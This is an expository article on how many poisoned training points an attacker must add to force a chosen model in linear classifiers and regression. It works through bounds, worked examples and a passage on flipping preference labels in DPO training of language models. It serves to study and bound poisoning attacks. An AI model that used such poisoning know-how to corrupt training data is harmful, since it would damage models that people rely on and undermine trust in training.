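# Lower bounds on poison counts and unreachable target models in data poisoning

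## What does it mean to reach a target model by adding data?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses the term when an adversary controls part of the training data, either by inserting samples or by modifying them. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) give the example of a spam filter that retrains on newly received mail. Spammers send messages padded with words common in legitimate mail, and the filter becomes less accurate after it trains on them. Most work on the limits of poisoning concerns indiscriminate poisoning, which aims to lower a model's overall accuracy on test data.

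An attacker who can only add data points may want training to produce a particular corrupted model. This may take some minimum number of added points, or it may be impossible with any number. Stating these limits precisely requires first defining what training does and what the attacker may do.

### Training as minimisation

A linear classifier has a parameter vector θ. It multiplies each feature of an input x by the matching parameter, adds up the results to get a score θᵀx, and predicts the label y = +1 if the score is positive and y = −1 if it is negative. Many linear models also add a constant, the bias, to every score. Appending a 1 to every x makes the bias one more entry of θ.

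A loss ℓ(θ; x, y) measures how badly θ fits one labelled point. Given a clean set of N honest points, training chooses the θ that minimises the average loss plus a penalty:

(1/N) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + C·R(θ)

R(θ) grows with the size of the parameters (a common choice is half the squared length of θ), and the regularisation strength C sets its weight. Three losses recur in this literature.

| Loss | Formula | Gradient in θ | Usual learner |
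|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | ½(y − θᵀx)² | (θᵀx − y)·x | Linear regression |
| Logistic | ln(1 + exp(−yθᵀx)) | −y·x / (1 + exp(yθᵀx)) | Logistic regression |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − yθᵀx) | −y·x if yθᵀx < 1, and 0 if yθᵀx > 1 | Support vector machine (SVM) |

The margin, yθᵀx, is positive when the classifier labels the point correctly. The hinge loss is zero once the margin reaches 1, while the logistic loss keeps shrinking as the margin grows but never reaches zero. In regression, y can be any number, and the squared loss penalises predictions that are too high or too low.

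The gradient of the loss is the vector of its slopes, one for each parameter. All three losses are convex (bowl-shaped), so if the penalty is convex too, a parameter vector minimises the training objective exactly when the objective's gradient is zero. The hinge loss has a kink at margin 1, where any value between the two neighbouring slopes counts as a gradient. The losses of neural networks are not convex in their parameters, so a zero gradient is necessary for a minimum but does not guarantee one. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) still defines reaching a model by a zero gradient, so that one definition covers both convex and non-convex models.

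Now suppose that an attacker adds m points. Training minimises the same objective over N + m points, and a parameter vector θ satisfies the optimality condition when

Σ over clean points ∇ℓ(θ) + Σ over poisoned points ∇ℓ(θ) + (N + m)·C·∇R(θ) = 0

Once the attacker chooses a target θ, the first sum is a fixed vector. The poisoned points have to cancel both this vector and the penalty term, which grows with m because training averages the loss. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) sums the loss instead, so its penalty has the same weight regardless of the amount of data. Because of this difference, point counts from the two conventions are not interchangeable.

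### What the attacker knows and may do

In the attack Suya and colleagues describe, the attacker sees the clean set, knows the training procedure, picks a target model and constructs a poison set. The model builder then trains on both sets together. The attacker cannot delete or edit clean points, which would typically require administrative access to the system.

Each poisoned point must come from a feasible set, which contains the inputs and labels that a training point may take. This set depends on the data. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) uses benchmarks in which pixels of handwritten digits must lie between 0 and 1, and word counts in the Enron spam dataset must be non-negative integers. Its Dogfish dataset consists of neural network features of dog and fish images, which may take any real value. In this attack model,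 the attacker may attach either label to any input. Narrowing the feasible set can raise the number of poisoned points needed to reach a target model, but cannot lower it.

NIST calls an attack with this much knowledge a white-box attack and acknowledges that the assumption is very strong. It analyses such attacks to test systems against the worst case. The assumption is also useful for lower bounds, because if an attacker who knows everything cannot produce a target model by adding 100 points, an attacker who knows less cannot either.

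The same reasoning does not cover a more powerful attacker, such as one who can replace clean points. Lu and colleagues compared adding points with replacing them, using logistic regression on the MNIST digit images at 3% poison. Accuracy fell by 22.97 percentage points when they added points and by 23.10 when they replaced them. The difference is tiny, but they chose the clean points to remove at random, and they expect an attacker who removed the most important ones to do better. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) is also about a minimum, but for a different attacker with a much narrower aim. This minimum is the smallest number of training labels that must change before one chosen prediction changes. In the paper's example, relabelling two training images out of thousands is enough to make a classifier read a particular 0 as a 4.

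The amount of poison can be given as the poison ratio ε = m/N, which compares added points with clean points, or as the share λ = ε/(1 + ε), which compares added points with the whole mixed dataset. With 1,000 clean points and 250 added ones, ε is 0.25 and λ is 0.2. Papers differ on which they call the budget. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, write ε for the share of the training set, which is λ in our notation. The distinction hardly matters at 1%, but some thresholds in this field are above 100%, which is possible for a ratio but not for a share.

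### Choosing a target and producing it

An indiscriminate attacker ultimately wants high test error, not a particular θ. The attacker's problem therefore has two levels. The inner problem is to train a model on data that includes the poison, and the outer problem is to choose the poison set that maximises that model's test error. The poison affects the test error only through the trained model. Koh and colleagues describe the full problem as intractable to solve exactly and say that even local search is slow.

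They get around this by first looking for what they call decoy parameters, which have high test error but low training error, and then looking for points that make training produce those parameters. Suya and colleagues, who credit Mei and Zhu (2015) with introducing target models to poisoning, split the problem the same way. They concentrate on the second step and take their targets from a heuristic.

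The lower bounds that follow apply only to the second step, and each holds for one given target model. If reaching one harmful model requires at least 500 added points, reaching another might still require only 50.

The second step has a benign counterpart called machine teaching, in which a teacher who knows the right model designs a training set to convey it to a learner. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, treat poisoning as a special case in which the attacker is the teacher and the victim is an unsuspecting student. They also show why the attacker must know the training procedure. Take a regression y = θx with one parameter and no bias. Ordinary least squares recovers θ from a single point on the desired line. If the learner adds a penalty of weight c on θ², the same point gives a smaller estimate. The teacher has to raise y by cθ/x to compensate,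 which requires knowing c. A poisoner must also overcome the N clean points the student already has, which pull the estimate towards a different value.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The strictest claim about an attack is that it reaches its target exactly. A target model is reachable if it satisfies the optimality condition on the mixed data for some allowed poison set, and unreachable otherwise. Showing that a target is unreachable at any poison ratio is a much stronger result than showing that it is unreachable within a stated ratio.

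Suya and colleagues point out that getting close to a target model takes fewer poisoning points than producing it exactly, so a lower bound for the exact target does not rule out getting close with fewer points. They measure the distance from one model to another by the largest amount by which the first model's loss exceeds the second's at any feasible point. They call a model ε-close to the target when this distance is at most ε (this ε is unrelated to the poison ratio). Their experiments on SVMs stop at a distance of 0.01 on the Adult income dataset and 2.0 on Dogfish.

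An attacker may also be able to do as much damage as the target model would by reaching a model with very different parameters. Doubling every entry of θ, for example, doubles every score and changes no prediction, but the new parameter vector may take a different number of poison points to reach. Liu and Zhu show how large the difference can be when the learner starts with no data. Teaching an SVM without a bias an exact θ takes a number of points equal to the penalty weight times the squared length of θ, rounded up. With weight 1 and a θ of length 10, that is 100 points, while teaching the same decision boundary takes only one. Lu and colleagues allow for this by letting the attacker name a set of sufficiently harmful models and counting the attack as a success if any of them is reachable. They acknowledge that checking an ambitious set may not be computationally feasible.

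A target model is reachable if some poison set produces it, even if a search fails to find that set. Suya and colleagues ran their own attack and an earlier one by Koh and colleagues against logistic regression on the Adult data, aiming to make the model misclassify one group of low-income people. With about 1,630 poison points each, the earlier attack left accuracy on that group at 95.8%, while the newer one reduced it to 0.5%. Someone who had tried only the earlier attack might have concluded that the model was robust.

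An attack that reaches its target with m poison points gives an upper bound of m on the minimum number needed. A lower bound requires a proof, because it has to cover every poison set of a given size, including those nobody has thought of. Liu and Zhu prove a lower bound on the size of any training set that produces a given model, then construct such a set. If its size equals the bound, the minimum is known. For poisoning, the main tools for proving lower bounds are the loss-comparison bound of Suya and colleagues, which uses the losses of two models, and the gradient threshold of Lu and colleagues, which uses the target's gradient on clean data.

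### A three-point example

An appendix to the paper by Lu and colleagues contains a dataset small enough to work through by hand. Its three clean points lie on a line, with positive labels at x = 1 and x = −1 and a negative label at x = 0. The learner is logistic regression with a slope, a bias and no regularization.

The two positive points are symmetric around zero, so neither a positive nor a negative slope lowers the loss, and training sets the slope to 0. Every input then gets the same score, the bias b, and the model's odds that a label is positive are exp(b) to 1. The gradient in b is zero when these odds equal the ratio of positive to negative labels. There are two positives and one negative, so exp(b) = 2 and b = ln 2, about 0.69.

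Suppose the target has slope 0 and bias 2 ln 2, about 1.39. Its odds are 4 to 1, which do not match the clean labels. At the target, a positive point at x contributes −1/5 to the bias entry of the gradient and −x/5 to the slope entry, while a negative point contributes 4/5 and 4x/5. Over the clean set, the slope entries cancel and the bias entries add up to −1/5 − 1/5 + 4/5 = 2/5. To cancel this gradient, the poison must contribute −2/5 to the bias entry and 0 to the slope entry.

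Two more positive points at x = 0 do this, since each contributes −1/5 to the bias and 0 to the slope. The mixed data then has four positives and one negative, so the odds are 4 to 1, and training on it returns the target exactly. The poison ratio is 2/3.

The attack does not reduce accuracy. The target is the clean model doubled, and both give every input a positive score, so both get the point at x = 0 wrong and the other two right. An attacker who cared only about accuracy could have had the same result without adding any data, but reaching the exact target still requires poison points.

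Two points are enough to reach the target. A single positive point at x = 0 gives odds of 3 to 1 and a bias of ln 3, about 1.10, which is closer but still too small. The attacker may put the point anywhere on the line and give it either label, though, so this example doesn't settle whether some other single point would work.

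## How does comparing losses prove a minimum number of poison points?

Two added points reach the target in the three-point example, but it is unclear whether one would be enough. Suya and colleagues prove a lower bound without searching over poison sets. Training returns the parameter vector with the lowest objective on the mixed data. If some other vector has a lower objective than the target no matter which m points the attacker adds, then m points are too few.

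### Statement of the bound

Let θp be the target model and let θ be a rival model, which can be any other parameter vector. L(θ) is the total loss of θ on the clean set, a sum over the N clean points and not an average. Theorem 2 of the paper gives this minimum for the number m of added points:

m ≥ [L(θp) − L(θ) + N·C·(R(θp) − R(θ))] / [sup(ℓ(θ; x, y) − ℓ(θp; x, y)) + C·(R(θ) − R(θp))]

The supremum (sup) is the largest value of the loss difference over all feasible points, or the value it approaches if there is no largest.

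The numerator is the amount by which the rival's objective is lower than the target's on clean data, with both objectives multiplied by N. L(θp) − L(θ) is the target's extra loss, and the second term adds the difference between the two penalties. The factor N appears in that term because training minimizes the average loss plus C·R(θ), and multiplying this by N gives the total loss plus N·C·R(θ).

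The denominator is the most that one added point can reduce this lead by. The attacker wants points that the target fits much better than the rival does, and the supremum measures how large that advantage can be. The denominator also includes a penalty term because each added point raises the total weight on the penalty by C. If the target has larger parameters than the rival, this makes each point less effective for the attacker. Suppose the penalty is half the squared length of θ, C is 0.001, the target has length 10, and the rival has length 2. The penalties are then 50 and 2 before weighting, so each added point removes 0.001 × 48 = 0.048 less of the lead than its loss difference alone would.

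### Proof

Multiply the training objective on the mixed data by N + m. This does not change which θ minimises it, and it lets us separate the clean data from the poison:

[L(θ) + N·C·R(θ)] + Σ over poisoned points [ℓ(θ; x, y) + C·R(θ)]

Call the numerator of the bound A and the denominator B. In the first bracket, the rival's value is lower than the target's by A. Each poisoned point adds one term to each model's total. The rival's term can exceed the target's by at most B, because B is computed at the feasible point where the loss difference is largest. After m points, the rival's total minus the target's is therefore at most m·B − A. If m·B is less than A, the rival has a lower objective than the target, and training cannot return the target. So m must be at least A/B.

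The last step divides by B, which is only valid if B is positive. Suya and colleagues show that it is positive for any target that training can produce from some dataset. On that dataset, the target has a lower average objective than the rival, so the loss difference plus the penalty difference is positive on average. B is the supremum of this sum over all possible points, so it is at least as large as the average and therefore positive. For other targets, B can be zero or negative, and if A is positive in that case, no number of poison points can remove the lead.

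The proof covers every poison set of size m because the only fact it uses about the poison points is that no feasible point can contribute more than B. It also requires training to find a global minimum, which happens when the objective is convex, but it does not use convexity directly. A neural network trained to a poor local minimum could end up at the target even though a rival model has a lower objective. Suya and colleagues limit their theoretical analysis to convex losses.

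### The three-point example again

The clean points are labeled positive at x = 1 and x = −1 and negative at x = 0. The target has slope 0 and bias ln 4. The learner has no penalty, so C is 0, and the bound is the difference in clean loss divided by the largest loss difference at any single point. The learner appends the 1 that multiplies the bias, so the attacker cannot change that 1.

At the target, each positive point has loss ln(5/4) ≈ 0.223 and the negative point has loss ln 5 ≈ 1.609, for a total of 2.056. The rival here is the clean model, with slope 0 and bias ln 2. Its loss is ln(3/2) ≈ 0.405 on each positive point and ln 3 ≈ 1.099 on the negative one, for a total of 1.910, which is 0.146 lower than the target's.

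Since both slopes are 0, the loss at an added point depends only on its label. A negative point would increase the rival's lead, because the target fits negative points worse than the rival does. A positive point reduces the lead by 0.405 − 0.223 = 0.182. The bound is 0.146/0.182 ≈ 0.80, so the attacker needs at least one point. This is obvious without the bound, because the clean data alone does not produce the target.

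A rival with bias ln 3 has a smaller lead, but a positive point also removes much less of it.

| Rival's bias | Rival's clean loss | Lead over the target | Most that one point removes | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln 2 | 1.910 | 0.146 | 0.182 | 0.80 |
| ln 3 | 1.962 | 0.094 | 0.065 | 1.46 |
| ln 3.5 | 2.007 | 0.049 | 0.028 | 1.74 |

(The last column uses unrounded figures.) Points come in whole numbers, so a bound of 1.46 means the attacker needs at least two. Two positive points at x = 0 produce the target, so the minimum is exactly two.

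Rivals with a nonzero slope give a bound of 0. The target's loss is the same at every x, while a sloped rival's loss grows without limit as x moves in one direction, so the denominator is infinite. Suya and colleagues note that their bound falls to 0 when the loss difference is unbounded, and they argue that the attacker really is very powerful in that case and may need only a few points. That argument applies only if the difference is unbounded for every rival. In the example, the inputs are unbounded, but comparing the target with the slope-0 rivals still proves that two points are necessary.

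### Which rival to use

Every rival gives a valid lower bound, because the target's objective must be at least as low as that of any other parameter vector. A poorly chosen rival gives a weak bound, but all the bounds hold at once, so the theorem takes their supremum over all rivals.

The clean model is a natural first choice because it has the lowest objective on clean data and therefore the largest lead. It may not be the best choice, though, because, as the example shows, it can differ so much from the target that a single well-placed point removes much of that lead.

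If the loss and penalty are convex, moving the rival in a straight line towards the target never lowers the bound. By convexity, the model halfway between them has an objective on clean data no higher than the average of theirs, so it keeps at least half of the rival's lead over the target. At every feasible point, its loss exceeds the target's by at most half as much as the original rival's does, and the same holds for the penalty. The bound's numerator is therefore at least half its original value and its denominator at most half, so the ratio cannot fall. In the example, the bound rises towards 2 as the rival's bias approaches ln 4.

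If the loss is convex, the feasible set is closed and bounded, and points may carry fractional weights, then the largest bound over all rivals equals the smallest total weight of poison that produces the target. This follows from a standard minimax theorem. It holds even though the worst feasible point in the denominator may differ from one rival to the next, while a real poison set has to overcome all rivals together. Using only whole points can require somewhat more poison, and nobody can evaluate every rival.

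In practice, Suya and colleagues compute a bound from each model their attack passes through on its way to the target and report the highest. In their SVM runs on the Dogfish data and on MNIST 1–7, which contains only the digits 1 and 7, the highest bound came from models around the middle of the run. This is consistent with the convexity argument, because the attack does not move in a straight line.

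In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) found that groups of inputs were much easier to attack when the target model's loss on clean data was only slightly higher than the clean model's. Their attacks on linear SVMs aimed to get at least half of a chosen group misclassified, and they tested many groups in two-dimensional synthetic datasets and the Adult income data. The difference in loss correlated with the size of the best attack they found, which may not be the true minimum. They also warn that the lower bound "has no direct interpretation" for the attacker's underlying goal, since it concerns only one target model.

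### Models that are only close to the target

An attacker may accept a model whose loss is at most ε above the target's at every feasible point, where ε is again a tolerance, not the poison ratio. Corollary 1 of Suya and colleagues extends the bound to these ε-close models.

The corollary requires closeness to work in both directions. If θ₁ is ε-close to θ₂, then θ₂ must be kε-close to θ₁ for some constant k. It also requires an upper limit R* on the penalty R(θ). The number of points needed to produce any model that is ε-close to the target is then at least

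[L(θp) − L(θ) − N·C·R* − N·k·ε] / [sup(ℓ(θ; x, y) − ℓ(θp; x, y)) + C·R* + k·ε]

for any rival θ. To derive this, apply Theorem 2 to the model θ′ that the attacker actually produces. Nobody knows θ′ in advance, so the bound has to hold for the most convenient one. The definition of closeness only stops θ′ from being much worse than the target. The danger for a lower bound is that θ′ is much better than the target on clean data, because it would then take fewer points to reach, and the second direction of closeness excludes this. It ensures that the loss of θ′ is at most kε below the target's at any point. Over N clean points that can reduce the rival's lead by N·k·ε, and it can add kε to what each poisoned point removes. The R* terms allow for the largest possible difference in penalty. (The last lines of the published proof print −kε in the denominator. This is a slip, and the +kε in the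 statement is correct.)

For the hinge loss, Suya and colleagues show that k can be r·q, where r limits the sum of the absolute values of the parameters and q limits the same sum for the features of an input. Their proof uses an input whose entries are all either 1/r or −1/r. An image with pixel values between 0 and 1 cannot have negative entries, so the result does not apply directly to such data.

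The deductions are large on MNIST 1–7, which has 13,007 clean points. Suya and colleagues use a tolerance of 0.1 there, so N·k·ε is about 1,300k. One of their SVM targets, which they aimed at 5% test error, has a total clean loss of 2,254.6. With k = 2, the deduction is about 2,600, which exceeds that loss, so the numerator is negative whichever rival one chooses and the corollary proves nothing. The Adult data has 15,682 clean points, but the tolerance is 0.01, so the deduction is only about 157k. For the corollary to prove anything, the target's average loss per clean point has to exceed the rival's by more than C·R* + kε. More clean data does not relax this requirement, and a fixed tolerance lowers the bound by more poison points as the clean set grows.

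The penalty limit can weaken the lower bound just as much. An SVM with all parameters at 0 has an average hinge loss of 1 and no penalty, so a trained SVM cannot have a penalty C·R(θ) above 1. This gives the general limit R* = 1/C that the paper suggests, which makes N·C·R* equal to N. On MNIST 1–7, N is 13,007, more than twice the clean loss of any of the three SVM targets in the main experiments. Suya and colleagues note that directly limiting the difference between the penalties of θ′ and the target gives a stronger bound. In their experiments, they avoid the corollary by running the attack first and then applying Theorem 2 to the exact model it produced.

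### Computing the bound

Computing the numerator only requires evaluating two known models on the clean set. The denominator is the largest loss difference over all feasible points, and how hard it is to find depends on the loss function.

For the hinge loss, the difference between two losses is piecewise linear in x. For a fixed label, the difference is linear in the region where both models have a margin below 1, and the region's boundaries are also linear. The same is true where only one margin is below 1. If the feasible set is convex, finding the maximum in each region is a convex optimisation problem that standard solvers handle reliably. The largest of these maxima is the supremum.

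The difference between two logistic losses is not concave, so a gradient-based search can stop at a local maximum. Suya and colleagues used such a search with random restarts, and their attack still worked well with the points it found. But if the search misses the true maximum, the denominator in the lower bound is too small and the claimed bound is too high. In the three-point example with the rival at ln 3, a search that found only half of the true maximum would double the bound from 1.46 to about 2.9. Rounding up would give a minimum of three points, although two are enough. For this reason, Suya and colleagues report no lower bounds for logistic regression. Lu and colleagues mention the same difficulty when they compare their own threshold with this bound.

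*A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) also found global guarantees for logistic regression hard to obtain, in a related problem. It fixes the number of added points and their labels and asks how high an attacker can push the loss on clean data. The paper rewrites the problem so that the only non-convex parts are products of two bounded variables. On eight datasets, this let a global solver prove much tighter upper bounds on the damage within a fixed time, but proving that an attack was the best possible remained difficult. This problem is harder than computing the denominator because the trained model is itself an unknown, whereas both models are fixed in the loss-comparison bound.

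A valid logistic bound can still be computed for a linear classifier, because the two losses depend on x only through the rival's margin, yθᵀx, and the target's margin, yθpᵀx. The range of the target's margin can be divided into short intervals. If linear constraints describe the feasible set, a linear programme then finds the rival's lowest possible margin within each interval. Combining that margin with the interval's highest target margin may overestimate the loss difference but never underestimates it. The largest of these estimates over all intervals and both labels is therefore a safe denominator, and shorter intervals bring it closer to the true supremum.

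Overestimating the supremum is safe because it can only lower the bound, so one can treat whole-number features, such as word counts, as if they could take any value in their range. For the logistic loss, a much cruder overestimate is the largest possible gap between the two models' margins, because the loss never changes by more than the margin does. With the rival at ln 3, this gap is ln 4 − ln 3 ≈ 0.288, compared with a true supremum of 0.065, and using it lowers the bound from 1.46 to 0.33.

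## How do gradients on clean data set a minimum poison ratio?

For logistic regression, the denominator of the loss-comparison bound is hard to compute because it requires a search over every feasible point. Lu and colleagues derive a lower bound that avoids this search. Their gradient threshold τ depends only on the target's parameters, its average gradient on the clean data, and a constant from the loss function.

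### When a target is reachable

Write w for the target's parameter vector, g(clean) for the average gradient of the loss at w over the clean set, and g(poison) for the average over the poison set. Dividing the optimality condition on the mixed data by N gives

g(clean) + ε·g(poison) = 0

A penalty adds the same vector, C·∇R(w), to every point's gradient, so we can treat it as part of the loss.

The attacker therefore needs poison whose average gradient is −g(clean)/ε. According to Theorem 1 of Lu and colleagues, w is reachable at poison ratio ε exactly when some allowed poison distribution has this average gradient. A distribution can give its points fractional weights, so a real poison set may need to be slightly larger.

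The condition can be pictured in a space with one axis per parameter, where each feasible point's gradient at w is a location. By mixing points in different proportions, the attacker can obtain any weighted average of these gradients, and these averages form a convex set, G. The attacker needs an average of −g(clean)/ε, which lies on the opposite side of the origin from g(clean). At a poison ratio of 1%, it is 100 times as far from the origin as g(clean). As ε grows, this location moves in a straight line towards the origin, and the target becomes reachable when the location enters G.

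If the attacker may copy clean points, then once −g(clean)/ε is inside G, it stays inside at every larger ratio ε. This is because G also contains g(clean) and is convex, so it contains the whole line segment from g(clean) to −g(clean)/ε, and the points for all larger ratios lie on that segment. The segment also passes through the origin, so if G does not contain the origin, the target is unreachable at any ratio.

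In the three-point example from the earlier sections, the target has slope 0 and bias ln 4. At the target, a positive point contributes −1/5 to the bias entry of the gradient and a negative point contributes 4/5, while the slope entry is proportional to x. Since x can be any number, G is a horizontal strip that covers all slope entries and the bias entries from −1/5 to 4/5. The clean gradient averages 0 for the slope and 2/15 for the bias, so the attacker needs a bias entry of −2/(15ε). With one added point, ε is 1/3 and the required entry is −2/5, which is below the strip, so one point is too few. With two, the required entry is −1/5, which is on the lower edge of the strip, so two are enough. The loss-comparison bound gives the same result.

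### The threshold for linear models

With thousands of parameters, it can be hard to tell whether G contains a given location. Theorem 2 of Lu and colleagues reduces the question to a single number for linear models. The loss of a linear model depends on x only through the score t = wᵀx, so a point's gradient is l′(t, y)·x, where l′ is the slope of the loss in the score. Now take the inner product of this gradient with w, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. This turns x into t, and the point contributes t·l′(t, y). The reachability condition implies

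⟨w, g(clean)⟩ + ε × (average of t·l′(t, y) over the poison) = 0

If ⟨w, g(clean)⟩ is positive, the poison has to make a negative contribution, and the question is how negative one point's contribution can be.

For the logistic loss, a point with margin s = yt contributes −s/(1 + eˢ). This is 0 at margin 0. It returns towards 0 at large margins, where the loss is almost flat. The lowest value lies where (s − 1)·eˢ = 1, which gives a margin of about 1.2785. At that margin, s/(1 + eˢ) equals s − 1, so no point contributes less than about −0.2785. The exact constant is W(1/e), where Lambert's function W(z) is the number u for which u·eᵘ = z. Dividing by it gives the threshold:

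τ = max{⟨w, g(clean)⟩ / 0.2785, 0}

No poison set with a ratio below τ can produce w, regardless of which points it contains.

If ⟨w, g(clean)⟩ is negative, the poison has to contribute a positive amount, and there is no upper limit on how much a single point can contribute. A point that the target misclassifies with margin −50 contributes almost 50. If features are allowed to be large enough, one such point can balance a large clean set, so τ is 0.

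The constant 0.2785 appeared earlier in Liu and Zhu's work, which used the same inner product for a learner that starts with no data. The training points for such a learner only have to overcome the penalty. The number of points needed to teach logistic regression an exact θ without a bias is the penalty weight times the squared length of θ, divided by 0.2785 and rounded up. With weight 1 and a θ of length 10, that is 360 points, compared with 100 for an SVM. The SVM needs fewer because a point's contribution to the inner product can be as low as −1 under the hinge loss, but only −0.2785 under the logistic loss.

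| Loss | Contribution of one point | Lowest value | Threshold if ⟨w, g(clean)⟩ > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | −s/(1 + eˢ) | −0.2785, at margin 1.28 | ⟨w, g(clean)⟩ / 0.2785 |
| Hinge | −s below margin 1, and 0 above it | −1, at margin 1 | ⟨w, g(clean)⟩ |
| Squared, any label | t(t − y) | No limit | 0 |
| Squared, labels between −Y and Y | t(t − y) | −Y²/4, at t = y/2 | 4⟨w, g(clean)⟩ / Y² |

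The inner product ⟨w, g(clean)⟩ is the rate at which the average clean loss rises when all the target's parameters grow in proportion. If it is positive, scaling the target down slightly would lower the clean loss, so the poison has to push the scale back up. Only points that the target already classifies correctly can do that. Under the logistic loss, their effect is weak because a confident, correct prediction leaves little loss to remove.

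The threshold is also a special case of the loss-comparison bound. Take a rival whose parameters are all 1% smaller than the target's. Its total loss on the clean data is lower than the target's by about 0.01 × N × ⟨w, g(clean)⟩, and each added point can reduce this gap by at most about 0.01 × 0.2785. Dividing the first number by the second gives Nτ, and the approximation becomes exact as the rival approaches the target. The best rival can therefore give a higher bound than τ but never a lower one, though τ takes only one pass over the clean data to compute.

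A penalty raises the threshold. If it is half the squared length of w, it adds C‖w‖² to the contribution of every point, clean or poisoned. The minimum ratio for logistic regression becomes

(⟨w, g(clean)⟩ + C‖w‖²) / (0.2785 − C‖w‖²)

as long as both parts are positive, where g(clean) leaves out the penalty. With ⟨w, g(clean)⟩ = 0.2, C = 0.001 and a target of length 10, the threshold rises from 0.72 to 1.68.

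### Why a ratio of τ is enough when features are unrestricted

So far, the poison only has to balance the clean gradient along w. To produce the target, it must cancel every entry of the gradient. Lu and colleagues show that an attacker who can choose x freely can do this without adding more poison.

The attacker places the poison on the line through the origin and g(clean). The gradient of a linear model at x is a multiple of x, so every poisoned point's gradient is a multiple of g(clean). Once the poison cancels g(clean) along w, it cancels the whole vector. For logistic regression with a positive ⟨w, g(clean)⟩, copies of a single point are enough. At ratio τ, the attacker gives that point a margin of 1.28, where its contribution along w is lowest. Above τ, the attacker uses a different margin. Koh and colleagues had already shown that two distinct points can often produce any reachable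 model, but that result does not limit how many copies the attacker needs.

If ⟨w, g(clean)⟩ is negative, the same construction works at any ratio above zero, and the poison's distance from the origin grows roughly as 1/ε. If the inner product is zero, every point x on the line has a score of 0 and, when labeled positive, a gradient of −x/2, so copies of the point 2g(clean)/ε with that label cancel the clean gradient.

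In the three-point example, the target's slope is 0, so only the bias entry contributes to the inner product, which is ln 4 × 2/15 ≈ 0.185. This gives τ ≈ 0.664, which Lu and colleagues round to 0.67. Multiplying τ by the number of clean points, three, gives 1.99, which rounds up to the true minimum of two poison points.

The exact threshold from the strip was 2/3, slightly above 0.664. The two differ because Theorem 2 assumes the attacker can choose every entry of x, including the appended 1 that multiplies the bias. At ratio 0.664, the construction would replace that 1 with about 0.92, but the learner fixes the entry at 1. Every positive point therefore has a margin of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, slightly above the best margin of 1.28, and contributes −0.2773 instead of −0.2785.

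The gap can be much larger. Suppose the target has half the clean model's bias, so its odds are √2 to 1. A larger bias would fit the clean data better, so the inner product is negative and τ is 0. But when the slope is 0, moving an added point along the x-axis changes neither its score nor its pull on the bias. Lowering the odds from 2 to √2 therefore takes at least 0.41 of a negative point, or a poison ratio of 0.14. For any learner with a bias or a limited feature range, τ is still a valid lower bound, but a ratio above it may not be enough.

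Lu and colleagues told reviewers in their *ICML 2023 rebuttal* that an attacker with a poison ratio below τ cannot get close to the target, but the theorem only rules out reaching the target exactly. The threshold changes smoothly with the target's parameters, so an attacker just below τ may still produce a model very close to the target. After one reviewer objected that a successful attack need not aim at a target model, Lu and colleagues added "Model-Targeted" to the paper's title.

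### Other directions and limited features

With unrestricted features, w is generally the only useful direction for the inner product, because in most other directions the attacker can choose x so that one point contributes as much as needed. When the features are bounded, other directions can give higher bounds. For any direction v with ⟨v, g(clean)⟩ > 0, the poison ratio must be at least ⟨v, g(clean)⟩ divided by the most one point can contribute in the opposite direction. Geometrically, when ε is below this bound, a hyperplane separates −g(clean)/ε from the convex set G. If G is closed and bounded, the best direction gives the exact threshold for poison with fractional weights.

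A simpler method is to compare lengths. If no feasible point has a gradient longer than B, then m points cannot cancel a total clean gradient longer than m·B. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) applies this idea to an attacker who flips labels instead of adding points. Each label records which of two responses a person preferred, and the learner is a log-linear model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO). Flipping a label changes the total gradient by a fixed vector of length at most 2β, where β is a scale parameter in the DPO loss. The attacker therefore needs at least as many flips as the length of the total clean gradient at the target divided by 2β. With β = 0.1 and a gradient of length 20, that is at least 100 flips. Even 100 may not be enough, because the vectors also have to add up to the right direction.

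### Squared loss: one point or 800

For the squared loss, a point contributes t(t − y). An attacker who can choose any label can make this as negative or as positive as needed, so every target is reachable at any ratio above zero. Lu and colleagues note that this remains true with a penalty on w. Liu and Zhu earlier found that, without any clean data, one point is enough to teach any nonzero model to penalised linear regression without a bias, and two points are enough when there is a bias.

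Suppose a clean dataset has 100 points, half at x = 1 and half at x = −1, each with y = x. Fitting y = wx by least squares gives a slope of 1, but an attacker wants a slope of −1. At w = −1, each clean point has gradient (−x − x)·x = −2, for a total of −200. Adding a single point at (10, −30), which has gradient (−10 + 30) × 10 = 200, cancels this total. The least-squares slope, which is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x², is then (100 − 300)/(100 + 100) = −1. With 10,000 clean points, one point at (100, −300) would have the same effect.

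Suppose |x| and |y| are at most 1. The largest positive gradient a point can have at the target is then 0.25, at (0.5, −1) and (−0.5, 1). The attacker needs 200/0.25 = 800 points, a poison ratio of 8, so poison makes up 89% of the mixed data.

No finite number of poison points at (1, −1) brings the slope to exactly −1, and adding 800 brings it only to −0.78. The point lies on the target line, so its loss and gradient there are both zero. To reach the target, the attacker has to use points beyond the line, and the limits allow them to be only slightly beyond it.

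The minimum here comes entirely from the limit on y. If only x had to stay between −1 and 1, the attacker would need just one point, (1, −201). If only y had to stay between −1 and 1, the minimum would still be 800, because moving x outside that range does not raise the gradient above 0.25. This agrees with the last row of the table above, where Y = 1 and ⟨w, g(clean)⟩ = 2 give a ratio of 8.

Lu and colleagues also tested unrestricted linear regression on synthetic data. Their attack, which adjusts poisoned points until the gradients cancel, produced the target at every poison ratio they tried. The less poison it used, the further the poisoned points lay from the clean data.

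### Breakdown points

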